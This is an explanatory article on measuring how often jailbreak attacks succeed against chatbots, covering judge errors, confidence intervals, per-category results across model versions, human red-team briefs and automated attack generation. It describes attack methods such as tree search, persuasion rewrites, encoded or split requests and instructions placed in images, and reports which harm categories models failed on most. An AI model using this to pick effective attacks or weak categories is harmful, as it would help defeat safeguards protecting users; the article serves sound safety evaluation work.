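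Dangerous technical subjects show a similar pattern. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked a judge that combines a small OpenAI model's scores for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. For this check, members of the red team at the research organisation FAR.AI labelled 600 responses to jailbreak attempts. The last column of the table shows the ASR this judge would report in each domain if the true rate were 2% everywhere, calculated from the paper's counts.

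| Domain | Violations flagged | Other responses flagged | Expected ASR at a true 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 40 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 1.3% |
| Chemical | 34 of 42 | 5 of 66 | 9.0% |
| Cyber | 39 of 44 | 0 of 92 | 1.8% |
| Explosives | 38 of 52 | 1 of 85 | 2.6% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 37 of 48 | 2 of 91 | 3.7% |

The chemical domain would look almost seven times as vulnerable as the biological one, and a team that allocated its attempts by measured success rate would concentrate on chemistry for no good reason.

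These numbers are an illustration and shouldn't serve as correction factors. For two thirds of the sample, the team chose about as many flagged responses as unflagged ones. In a test where the judge flags few responses, such a sample contains too many caught violations and false alarms, so it overstates both the TPR and the FPR. The counts are also small, so zero false alarms in 20 biological responses is compatible with an FPR of up to 16%.

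Human labels also contain errors. When the FAR.AI reviewers rechecked the 84 responses on which the judge and the human disagreed, without knowing which label came from which, they reversed the human label in 18 cases. They didn't recheck the cases where the two agreed, so the recheck could only raise the judge's measured accuracy.

A judge's error rates can also differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both actually fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge scores one at 46% and the other at 60%, because it makes more misses on the first and more false alarms on the second. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested using error rates measured on one model to correct results for another. He had language models grade answers to exam questions and summarised each judge's quality as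 TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading one model and 0.09 when grading another.

The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so any error in the borrowed rates has a larger effect when the judge is weak. In one of Fiedler's cases, the corrected comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A company checking whether a fix worked faces the same risk, because retraining may change the style of the chatbot's responses and therefore the judge's error rates. The company should label some responses from before and after the fix in each category it cares about.

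### Confidence intervals for the pilot

Even with a perfect judge, 100 attempts leave a good deal to chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The textbook version, the measured rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for low rates. With no successes at all it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as though the company had proved that the chatbot never fails. Wilson's interval avoids this:

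[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Category | Successes in 100 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 30 | 21.9% to 39.6% |
| Harassment | 10 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| Weapons | 0 | 0% to 3.7% |

Fraud is clearly the weakest category. Harassment is probably worse than self-harm, even though their intervals overlap slightly, since a gap of 10 to 2 would arise only about 3% of the time if their true rates were equal. It is unclear whether self-harm is worse than weapons, because the two categories had only two successes between them, and with equal true rates both would fall in the same category about half the time. The upper end of the self-harm interval is also more than ten times the lower end, so the company can't yet tell whether the problem is minor or serious.

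### What zero successes can rule out

If the true rate on weapons is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is close to

p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 0 successes in 100 attempts, it gives an upper limit of 3%. The Wilson interval's upper limit is 3.7% because the interval is two-sided, leaving 2.5% of the probability on each side, while the rule of three leaves 5% on one side. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, reports an exact upper limit of 3.6% for a test condition with no successes, which is the two-sided limit for 0 successes in 100 attempts.

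The 3% is an upper limit, and the actual rate could be far lower. A chatbot that failed on one in every 200 weapons attempts would get through the pilot without a failure about 61% of the time. To lower the limit to 0.5%, the company would need 600 attempts without a failure, and for 0.1% it would need 3,000.

The limit also applies only to violations the judge can detect. If the judge catches a fraction TPR of violations, the limit on the true rate becomes 3/(n × TPR). With 100 responses, a judge that misses a third of violations, as FAR.AI's did in biology, raises the limit from 3% to 4.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer-transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect and flagged nothing in one dataset. With a TPR of 0.2, zero flagged responses in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

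The company can apply the same rule to the responses its judge did not flag. Suppose people read 200 of the 933 unflagged self-harm responses from the earlier example and find no violation. Up to 1.5% of the unflagged responses, or about 14, could still be violations, compared with the 18 that the judge caught.

### Repeated attempts on one goal

All these intervals assume that the 100 attempts are independent, which is false if the company wrote five weapons goals and tried each one 20 times. Attempts on one goal tend to succeed or fail together, because a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again. *Depth, Not Breadth* found an extreme case, in which some goals succeeded on nearly every attempt and many never succeeded in 100 attempts. A single beta distribution, as used in partial pooling, did not fit these results.

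In the worst case, each goal either always succeeds or never does, and the 19 repeats add no information. The company has then effectively observed 0 successes in 5, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%.

Usually the truth lies in between. If m is the number of attempts per goal and ρ the correlation between attempts on the same goal, n attempts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 attempts per goal and a correlation of 0.2, 100 attempts count as about 21. The interval for fraud would widen from 22–40% to roughly 15–51%.

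A team that doesn't know ρ can resample its own data. It draws goals at random with replacement, keeps all the attempts for each goal, recalculates the ASR, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the ASR varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method in another field, where many comparisons come from the same scientific paper. In each round it resamples whole papers and also redraws the judge's error rates, so the final interval covers both sources of uncertainty. With only five goals, though, resampling can't make up for the hundreds of weapons requests the team didn't test.

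To estimate a single-attempt rate, the company should therefore spread its 100 attempts over as many goals as it can write. If it wants a best-of-20 rate, it has to make 20 attempts per goal, and its sample size is the number of goals.

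## How much success rates differ between categories and how long the differences last

In the company's pilot, 30% of fraud attempts succeeded and none of the weapons attempts did. Success rates on real models can be just as uneven. But a model's weak categories often change when its developer releases a new version, and they can look different when a tester uses a different attack.

### Three Claude models under the same attacks

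*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) describes tests run at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence on three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The tests used 7,826 attack goals in 10 categories and 55 subcategories. Another language model, altered so that it would not refuse, wrote the attacks.

Two attack methods each made one attempt at every goal on all three models, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. In tree search, the attacker model writes several versions of a request, scores the target's replies and develops the most promising versions over up to three rounds. In persuasion, the attacker model rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without feedback. Tree search sends many messages per attempt, so its success rate is closer to a best-of-k rate than to the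 chance that one message works.

A scoring model flagged possible successes, and five judge models, each from a different company, reviewed them. Franco counted an attempt as successful if at least four of the five judges rated the response harmful. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, calculated from the study's combined counts for the two methods.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
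|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Criminal and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Sexual, violent and culturally offensive content | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Ethical and social harm, such as hate speech | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Decisions and cognition, such as medical advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
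| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| All attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Opus 4.8 failed about five times as often in its worst category as in its best. The ratio was about 12 for Fable 5.1 and 19 for Fable 5, although Fable 5's best category had only four successful attacks.

The overall rates would mislead someone choosing a model for a children's app. Opus 4.8 looks safer than Fable 5.1 overall but failed about twice as often on child safety. Fable 5 had the lowest overall rate and the lowest rate in eight categories. (Franco says nine, but the counts put Opus 4.8 slightly ahead on information and politics.)

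The categories also differ in size, from about 300 goals on intellectual property to about 1,600 on decisions and cognition, so large categories affect the overall rates most. Giving every category equal weight would change the rates to 5.6%, 2.5% and 7.3%, with the models in the same order.

Failure rates differ even more between subcategories. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts at psychological manipulation, in a category that averaged 9.5%. The study's summary gives the 45.6% figure for persuasion alone, but its results section gives it for both methods combined. Fable 5.1 also had high failure rates on white-collar crime (31.7%) and violence or gore (27.6%). Opus 4.8's worst subcategories were phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and exploit development (21.9%). Neither Fable model failed on exploit development. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%, despite its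 low overall failure rate.

These subcategory figures are less certain than the category rates. The smallest subcategory has 28 goals, or 56 attempts on each model. Six successes would give a rate of 10.7%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 21%. A list of the worst results also tends to include rates that are high partly by chance, because it takes the highest of 165 rates (55 subcategories for each of three models).

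### How the attack changes the order

Child safety was Fable 5's weakest category, with an attack success rate of 5.2% averaged across two methods. Tree search succeeded on 76 of about 750 goals, or 10.2%, while persuasion succeeded on one. A team that used only persuasion would have concluded that Fable 5 was almost perfectly safe in this category.

Franco also ran a third method, which repeatedly rewrites one prompt in response to the target's refusals. Against Opus 4.8, it succeeded on 18.5% of cybersecurity goals and 4.8% of criminal and economic goals. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% and 11.5% respectively. The success rate for cybersecurity was therefore almost four times the rate for crime with repeated rewriting, but nearly the same with tree search.

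This third campaign covered only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8, but these included all or nearly all of the two categories compared here. A software bug stopped the Fable 5 run after 27 subcategories, and Franco abandoned the Fable 5.1 run because of the cost.

### From one version to the next

Cybersecurity was the second-worst category for Opus 4.8 and the best for Fable 5. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, child safety moved from worst to eighth, and criminal and economic harm moved from seventh to worst.

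Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two such orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K³ − K)

Here K is the number of categories and d is the difference between a category's two ranks. The correlation is 0.24 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 0.36 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Two unrelated orderings of ten categories would have a correlation of 0.36 or higher about 15% of the time. But most of the change between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came from child safety and crime, and the correlation for the other eight categories is 0.79.

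A category's success rate can also stay almost the same while the results for individual attack methods change a lot. The child safety rate was 5.2% for Fable 5 and 5.0% for Fable 5.1, but successes under tree search fell from 76 to 41, while successes under persuasion rose from 1 to 34. If the goals were independent and the true rates equal, chance would produce a difference as large as the one for tree search less than once in a thousand comparisons.

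Dividing attempts on Fable 5 according to Opus 4.8's outdated category rates would be hardly better than dividing them equally. With 1,000 attempts using the same two methods, a team should expect about 27 violations if it divides them in proportion to Opus 4.8's rates, compared with 25 from an equal split and 36 from a division based on Fable 5's own rates. Using Opus 4.8's rates, it would make 166 attempts on cybersecurity and probably find nothing there.

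Dividing attempts according to Fable 5's rates would work better for Fable 5.1 and should find about 85 violations, compared with 73 from an equal split and 95 from using Fable 5.1's own rates. But the team would make only 69 attempts on criminal and economic harm, where Fable 5.1 is now weakest, and 208 on child safety. A company that updates its chatbot therefore needs a new pilot in every category.

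Neither comparison isolates the effect of a new version. Opus and Fable are separate product lines, so the first comparison is not between successive versions of one model. Fable 5.1 is a direct successor, but Franco used a newer attacker model on it than on the other two, and the scoring model that guided tree search also changed.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker can't explain the whole difference, partly because it should have raised both methods' success rates about equally, whereas persuasion became 18 times as successful and tree search 1.7 times. This argument is weak because persuasion gets only one try and so depends heavily on how well the attacker writes, while tree search can make up for poor writing with more tries. Franco's better argument is that a stronger attacker shouldn't have made child safety look safer under tree search. However, the new scoring model might have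 done so if it missed successes that the old one would have flagged. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco has not done this.

OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 avoids this problem because it gives category scores for six models on the same difficult conversations, rather than copying scores from earlier publications. Between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, the failure rate fell from 6.6% to 4.3% on nonviolent illicit behaviour but rose from 5.7% to 7.5% on extremism, so extremism went from having the lower failure rate of the two to having the higher.

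Other differences in those data lasted. All six models failed more often on violent than on nonviolent illicit behaviour, so a team relying on the older figures would have known which category was worse. It would not have known by how much, because the violent rate was 1.5 times the nonviolent rate for GPT-5.3 Instant and almost 14 times for GPT-5.6 Sol (4.1% against 0.3%).

A category's success rate can also change within days. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before OpenAI released it in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the biological filters around the model switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Mowshowitz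 (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing jailbreak resistance get worse.

### Three explanations for a low rate

A low success rate may mean that the target is robust, the attacker is weak or the judge is strict. Franco's study contains examples of all three.

Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, were the weakest attack, succeeding in 17 of 46,956 attempts on Fable 5 (0.04%). Tree search succeeded in 393 of 7,826 attempts (5.0%). A low success rate from fixed disguises alone is poor evidence of safety, because a stronger automated attack may succeed much more often.

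Running the same attack for longer may help less. Just over half of tree search's successes against each Fable model came in the first of three rounds.

The judges matter as well. Franco kept each judge's verdict and recalculated the rates with different numbers of votes required.

| Model | One vote | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
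| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

The responses are identical in every column, yet Opus 4.8's rate falls from 10.4% to 1.4%. Opus 4.8 is the worst model if one vote is enough, while Fable 5.1 is the worst if three or more are required. One judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20% of the flagged attempts, compared with 58% to 67% for the others, so whether a vote is unanimous depends mostly on Gemini. Franco published this comparison only for whole models. The effect could differ by category, since judges often make more errors on some subjects than on others.

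All these rates may still be too low, because the panel reviewed only flagged attempts and so could not catch successes that the scoring model had missed.

If neither the attacker nor the judge explains a low success rate, the target is probably robust, but how it resists attacks still matters. The models differed greatly in how often they returned any text. The measured success rate is the share of attempts that got a reply, multiplied by the success rate among those replies. The reply shares below are calculated from Franco's figures.

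| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: attempts with a reply | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Tree search: success among replies | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: attempts with a reply | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion: success among replies | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against tree search attacks comes from not replying, but it remains much safer against persuasion attacks even when it does reply. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion.

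That conclusion is tentative because each model replied to a different set of prompts. If Fable 5 gave empty replies to the most obvious attacks, the ones it answered were harder to recognise, and its 9.7% is not directly comparable with Opus 4.8's 10.1%. An empty reply is also a successful defence if the concern is preventing harm. But it matters to the developer whether a filter or the model itself stopped the attack, because a filter is easy to loosen or remove.

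Anthropic's safeguards may explain the very low cybersecurity rates. Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. Fable 5's 0.3% may therefore reflect those safeguards more than the model, and assuming the same rate for Mythos 5 would be risky. The two current models have the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

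The safeguards also change between versions. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 more permissive than Fable 5 by allowing it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Successful cybersecurity attacks rose from 4 to 17 in Franco's test. Part of this increase may reflect Anthropic's deliberate choice to allow more, and the newer attacker may also have contributed.

### Which published rates can be compared

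Developers publish category results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model responds safely in each category. The test conversations come from real use, but OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. It also ran the tests without the filters that protect the released product. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

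The same card covers jailbreaks in only three areas: biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks by having attacker models write prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. This puts the older models at a disadvantage, so part of a new model's improvement may come from the choice of prompts. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training the new model, which tests whether its defences generalise but doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage. OpenAI also reports that refusals on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It credits new training techniques, but the choice of prompts may have contributed here too.

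Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long public contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave in 44 specified ways, such as revealing secrets or using a tool for a forbidden action. About 62,000 attempts succeeded. The share of successful chats ranged from 1.47% for a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. The models are now old, but the contest shows that such a rate is a poor measure of what determined attackers can do.

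Every model failed many times on all 44 behaviours. The top five competitors each finished with 924 different successes, which equals 44 behaviours on 21 models, so they had probably broken every behaviour on every model. For competitors this skilled, a best-of-k rate would be close to 100% for nearly every behaviour. The low rate per chat depends on how many tries they needed and how many less skilled people took part. Gray Swan's initial results rank the models by success rate but not the behaviours, so a team can't use them to decide which behaviour to test most.

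Franco's 5.0% for Fable 5.1 on child safety, OpenAI's 4.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on violent illicit behaviour and Gray Swan's rates per chat can't be ranked against each other, because they measure different things. Franco's figure combines whole automated searches with single rewritten requests, OpenAI's is based on responses to difficult real conversations, and Gray Swan's are based on chats with human competitors. The goals and judges also differ. OpenAI warns against directly comparing its latest scores even with those in its own earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change over time.

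## Human testers and the instructions they are given

A company can learn little about its own chatbot from other developers' attack success rates, so it has to run its own attacks. Human testers usually write the first ones. These testers are slow and expensive, but they can work out how a fraudster would use the chatbot and recognise which answers would actually help the fraudster.

### Scope, access and recruitment

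Anthropic's work on elections is a well-documented case of human testing for a single policy. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes its policy vulnerability testing at the time. The company and outside specialists first chose topics, such as the mechanics of voting, equal treatment of candidates and the targeting of voters. They were looking for wrong answers to voters' honest questions and for ways someone might use the model to break the usage policy. Anthropic ran more than a dozen rounds of this testing for the 2024 elections and still listed the method among its current practices in July 2026.

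*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting each area of testing with a hypothesis about who might harm whom, and how. OpenAI staff choose the first areas because they know the earlier test results and the model's expected new abilities. Outside experts then narrow or extend the list.

A team testing a fraud policy might hypothesise that a scammer uses the chatbot to write to elderly bank customers. Microsoft's red team would also consider a customer who triggers a failure by accident, for example by asking whether a suspicious message is genuine. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a team can skip attacks that require abilities the model lacks. If a small model can't decode encoded text, testing it with encoded requests is probably wasted effort.

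The team must also choose which version to attack. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing a model without safeguards can reveal its underlying risks early, but the model behaves differently from the finished product, and findings may be out of date by launch. The released product has every filter in place, but by then the public is already using it. A company that wants to measure how often attacks on its public chatbot succeed should test the version closest to release, with the filters on.

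The choice of testers affects how deeply they explore risks. Feffer and colleagues' 2024 survey of six exercises found that handpicked experts had fewer time limits than crowdworkers and examined risks in more detail. Some teams recruit people affected by the harm they are testing for. One study at KAIST, a Korean university, used testers who had experienced stereotyping in Korea.

### Writing the brief

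Testers need written instructions, called a brief. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a brief might describe the model and its safeguards, explain how to use the interface, name the priority risks and set a format for recording results. OpenAI often gave open-ended instructions to people looking for new risks. More structured tests could name the subjects and threats in advance.

In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers chose their own subjects and left some untested. Google DeepMind's 2024 STAR method instead assigns testers combinations of a rule to break, a topic and an affected group, so the organisers decide how the attempts are spread over the policy.

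The drawback is that the number of combinations grows quickly. If the company crossed its five harassment subcategories with four settings and six groups, it would have 120 combinations, more than the pilot's 100 attempts. It could instead test 30 combinations, carefully chosen to include every pairing of subcategory with setting, subcategory with group, and setting with group. With 90 attempts, it could try each pairing at least three times. That might expose a severe weakness, but it is far too few attempts to estimate a failure rate for any one pairing.

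### An experiment on the wording of briefs

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, studied how much instructions affect red-teaming results. They first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and identified 13 ways in which instructions vary. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some defined each category of harm, while others did not define harm at all. Two tests of the same system for the same harm could therefore use almost entirely different instructions.

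The team then ran an experiment in which language models carried out all the attacks. It started from five briefs that Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute had written for people. A model rewrote each brief at three levels of specificity for each of three domains: harm to people's autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm. This produced 45 sets of instructions. At the low level, a brief named only the domain, such as physical harm. The medium level named a subtype, such as loss of life, and the high level added a particular example of that subtype.

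The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set. These didn't work as first written, so an established algorithm, PAIR, refined them over repeated tries. The team ran 22,500 attacks in total against five open-weight models, and 20,812 gave valid results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the responses out of 10, and the team counted an attack as successful if the score was 6 or more.

| Harm domain | Low specificity | Medium | High |
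|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All attacks | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

The overall attack success rate recovered at high specificity only because of the results for psychological harm. In the other two domains, the rate fell steadily as briefs became more specific. Some individual targets had much larger falls. For physical harm on GLM-5.2, the largest target, the rate fell from 13.9% at low specificity to about 5% at the other two levels. For autonomy on Mistral-7B-v0.1, a much smaller model, it fell from 23.8% to 13.8% and then to 9.7%. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe physical harm triggers the model's refusals, and that a narrow brief on autonomy restricts the attacker's search.

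The team used only one subtype and one example in each domain, so a rate may also have changed because that harm was easier or harder to elicit, regardless of any effect of specificity. A broad brief lets the attacker drift towards easy requests. A company testing its fraud rule shouldn't broaden the brief just to get more successes, because the extra ones may have little to do with fraud.

The choice of harm domain mattered nearly as much as the choice of target. In the team's statistical model, a one-standard-deviation shift between targets multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and the same shift between domains multiplied them by 1.24. These shifts would raise the average success rate from about 17% to about 21% and 20%, respectively.

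In the same study, briefs with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Briefs that defined the harm had a lower rate than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). Short and long briefs (18.0% and 19.2%) had higher rates than medium-length ones (14.9%).

These last findings are observational, because the team compared briefs that already contained examples or definitions with briefs that didn't, rather than adding them to randomly chosen briefs. There were only five original briefs. Those from Anthropic and the UK institute had examples, and the ones from Meta and the UK institute had definitions. Anthropic's "examples" were suggested topics rather than demonstrations of successful attacks.

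One unusually effective brief could explain both results. If each brief produced about the same number of valid attacks, the published averages imply that attacks from Anthropic's brief succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than attacks from Meta's. Suppose Anthropic's brief was 13 points better than every other brief, and the others were equally good. Briefs with examples would then average 6.5 points higher than those without, and briefs with definitions would average 4.3 points lower than those without. The gaps in the study were 7.3 and 3.6 points. Five briefs are too few to tell whether examples help or definitions hinder.

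It is also uncertain whether these findings apply to people. Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model, first as the attacker and then as the target, and found the same main patterns, but this doesn't show that people would respond the same way. The researchers suggest that a definition of harm may trigger safety refusals, and GLM-4.7-Flash did refuse to write attacks when its reasoning mode was on. A paid tester would be unlikely to react to a definition that way. People can also ask the organisers what an instruction means, and they have no algorithm refining their first attempts.

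In policy-specific testing, a definition also keeps testers' attempts within the scope of the rule, so the company should keep its definition of fraud even if fewer attempts succeed. Whether to include examples depends more on the aim. Examples may help a team that wants many violations, but a team looking for new kinds of failure risks getting variations on the ones it gave.

The company could compare two versions of its brief by assigning testers to them at random, but it would need about 430 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one for examples. Few human exercises are that big. It is more practical to keep the brief the same between rounds and publish it with the results, or at least describe it if the full text could help attackers. Any confirmed success shows that the target can fail, but a low success rate is hard to interpret without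 knowing what the testers were trying to do. Feffer and colleagues go slightly further and call any success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable".

### Attacking and adjudicating

In Anthropic's 2024 exercise, the experts began with questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as which forms of ID Ohio accepts or how to register in Cape Town. They then moved on to more adversarial requests. They tried each prompt several times and compared the responses with Anthropic's policies. Starting with ordinary questions helps to show whether a model misleads honest users or fails only under attack.

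Testers can find serious weaknesses without advanced mathematics. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that simple handmade attacks often work as well as methods that calculate an attack from the model's internal workings, and sometimes better. In one Microsoft test, a model that usually refused illegal requests when they were typed often complied when testers put the instructions on an image.

OpenAI asked its testers to record their findings in a set format, which commonly included the conversation, the category, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. The reasons mattered because the tester's verdict wasn't final. After the exercise, OpenAI's staff decided whether an existing policy covered each finding and whether the response broke that policy. If no policy applied, they considered writing one or changing how the model should behave.

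Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A finding like this can matter a great deal even if it falls outside the category being tested. If that category is fraud, the company should report the finding separately and leave it out of the fraud success rate. The company should also have someone other than the tester judge each response.

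Anthropic met with its outside experts after each round to discuss the results and decide what to fix first. The tests on election administration had shown that an earlier Claude model sometimes gave wrong or outdated information about voting. The meetings produced about ten remedies, including telling users when the model's knowledge ended and referring them to authoritative sources.

### From findings to a repeatable test

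A team can't ask its experts to repeat all their testing whenever the model changes. In 2024, Anthropic therefore had a language model write variations on the experts' questions, and one of the resulting tests had over 700 questions about elections in the European Union. Staff read a random sample of 64 and judged 89% to be relevant extensions of the experts' work.

With a sample of 64, the true share of relevant questions could plausibly be from 79% to 95%, so between about 40 and 150 of the 700 questions may have been irrelevant. Anthropic argued that the large number of questions compensated for this noise. More questions reduce random error, but they don't remove the bias if the model handles irrelevant questions better or worse than relevant ones. The company would do better to have someone read all 700 and delete the irrelevant ones, which might take a day or two.

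Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a more balanced test than the company's earlier one. It pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of an influence campaign, they scored 94% and 90%, respectively.

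A perfect score on 300 harmful requests is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%, by the rule of three. The conversations were also much better at revealing failures than the single requests. Once models pass nearly every item, a fixed test can show that an old problem has returned but is unlikely to find a new one, so experts have to write harder goals.

### What expert time buys

Experts are most valuable for judging whether an answer would work. Fluent laboratory instructions may contain a mistake that makes them useless, and a layperson or an automated judge may not notice it. Ahmad and colleagues expected this problem to grow, because testers need more knowledge to assess a more capable model.

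OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes red-teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, from expert probing, which assesses what a model can do. Biology specialists tried their own scenarios on models trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. They then scored how much the answers would help an expert like themselves and how much they would help a novice. Outside groups do similar work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes scientists manually assessing how a version of the model without safeguards answered biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses.

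These scores measure severity more than success rate. An expert who finds that a model gives dangerous help without its safeguards has not shown how often an attacker could get past them. The company needs both measures for its weapons category and should record them separately.

Local knowledge helps for similar reasons. Someone from Cape Town is more likely to notice a wrong answer about registering to vote there, and a member of a targeted group may recognise an insult that others miss. After interviewing people who build and use red-teaming datasets, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues concluded that how these practitioners think about risk leads them to overlook context, the type of interaction and the particular user. The researchers found that harm can also come from longer conversations and exchanges across languages and cultures, which a list of single English prompts would not cover.

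Feffer and colleagues reviewed red-teaming exercises in 2026, including one that paid participants $38 for a brief session and another that paid cybersecurity professionals $2,000 for ten hours. Suppose the company pays the professional rate of $200 an hour and each attempt takes 15 minutes, including notes. Its pilot of 400 attempts would cost $20,000. Bringing the upper limit on the failure rate for weapons down to 0.1% would take 3,000 attempts, even if none succeeded, and would cost $150,000.

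Human tests are usually small, so their success rates have wide margins of error. Experts can add more by writing realistic goals and judging difficult cases than by making thousands of similar attempts, which automated attackers can do far more cheaply.

Hiring outside testers doesn't guarantee independence. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on their results. But the assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. Readers of a published assessment should know about these terms, particularly if it reports no serious failures.

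Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material can also harm testers psychologically, especially members of marginalised groups. Their experience often makes them good judges of harassment. The paper recommends informed consent, fair pay and access to mental health support. A company could also let testers decline particular topics and limit the time they spend on the worst material.

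Automating the attacks reduces this exposure but does not end it, because people still have to check some of the results. Feffer and colleagues used no human attackers, but they still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the responses.

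## Generating attacks automatically from a policy

A language model can write thousands of attacks from a category's written definition, far more cheaply than human testers can. The four main designs differ in what the attacker starts from and how it gets feedback on which attacks work.

| Design | Input | Loop | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass sampling | A category's definition | Write thousands of attacks, test them all and keep those that work | A pool of successful attacks | Depends on how skilled the attacker model already is |
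| Reinforcement learning | A stated goal and a test for whether an attack achieved it | Reward successful attacks and update the attacker | A trained attacker | Repeats itself and may drift from the goal |
| Archive | A grid of categories and attack styles | Rewrite a stored attack to fit another cell and keep the better of the two | The best attack found for each cell | Finds nothing outside the grid |
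| Rule-aware attacker | An agent's business rules and a forbidden request | Plan a deception, then hold a conversation | Conversations, some ending in a forbidden action | Needs the rules and carefully built test cases |

### Sampling from a policy description

Hu and colleagues' Jailbreak-Zero is the simplest of these designs. The attacker model receives a category's name and definition, with no list of tricks or sample attacks, and writes up to 20,000 proposals without feedback. The target answers each proposal five times, and a proposal counts as successful only if a judge finds that all five answers violate the policy. If the real target is expensive or limits requests, the team can test the proposals on a small open model first and send only the best ones to the real target.

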